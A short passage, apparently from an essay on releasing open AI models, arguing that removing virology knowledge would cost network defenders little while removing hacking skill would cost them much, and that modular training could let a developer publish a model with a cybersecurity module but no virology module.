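How much a restriction hurts defenders also depends on which ability is removed. People defending a computer network would lose almost nothing if open models lacked virology knowledge, since nobody needs it to read a log or repair a server, but removing hacking skill would eliminate much of what makes an open model useful in such an emergency. If modular training worked at full size, a developer could publish a model with its cybersecurity module but without its virology module. That would be sensible as long as defenders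 kept fixing flaws faster than attackers with the same model could exploit them.
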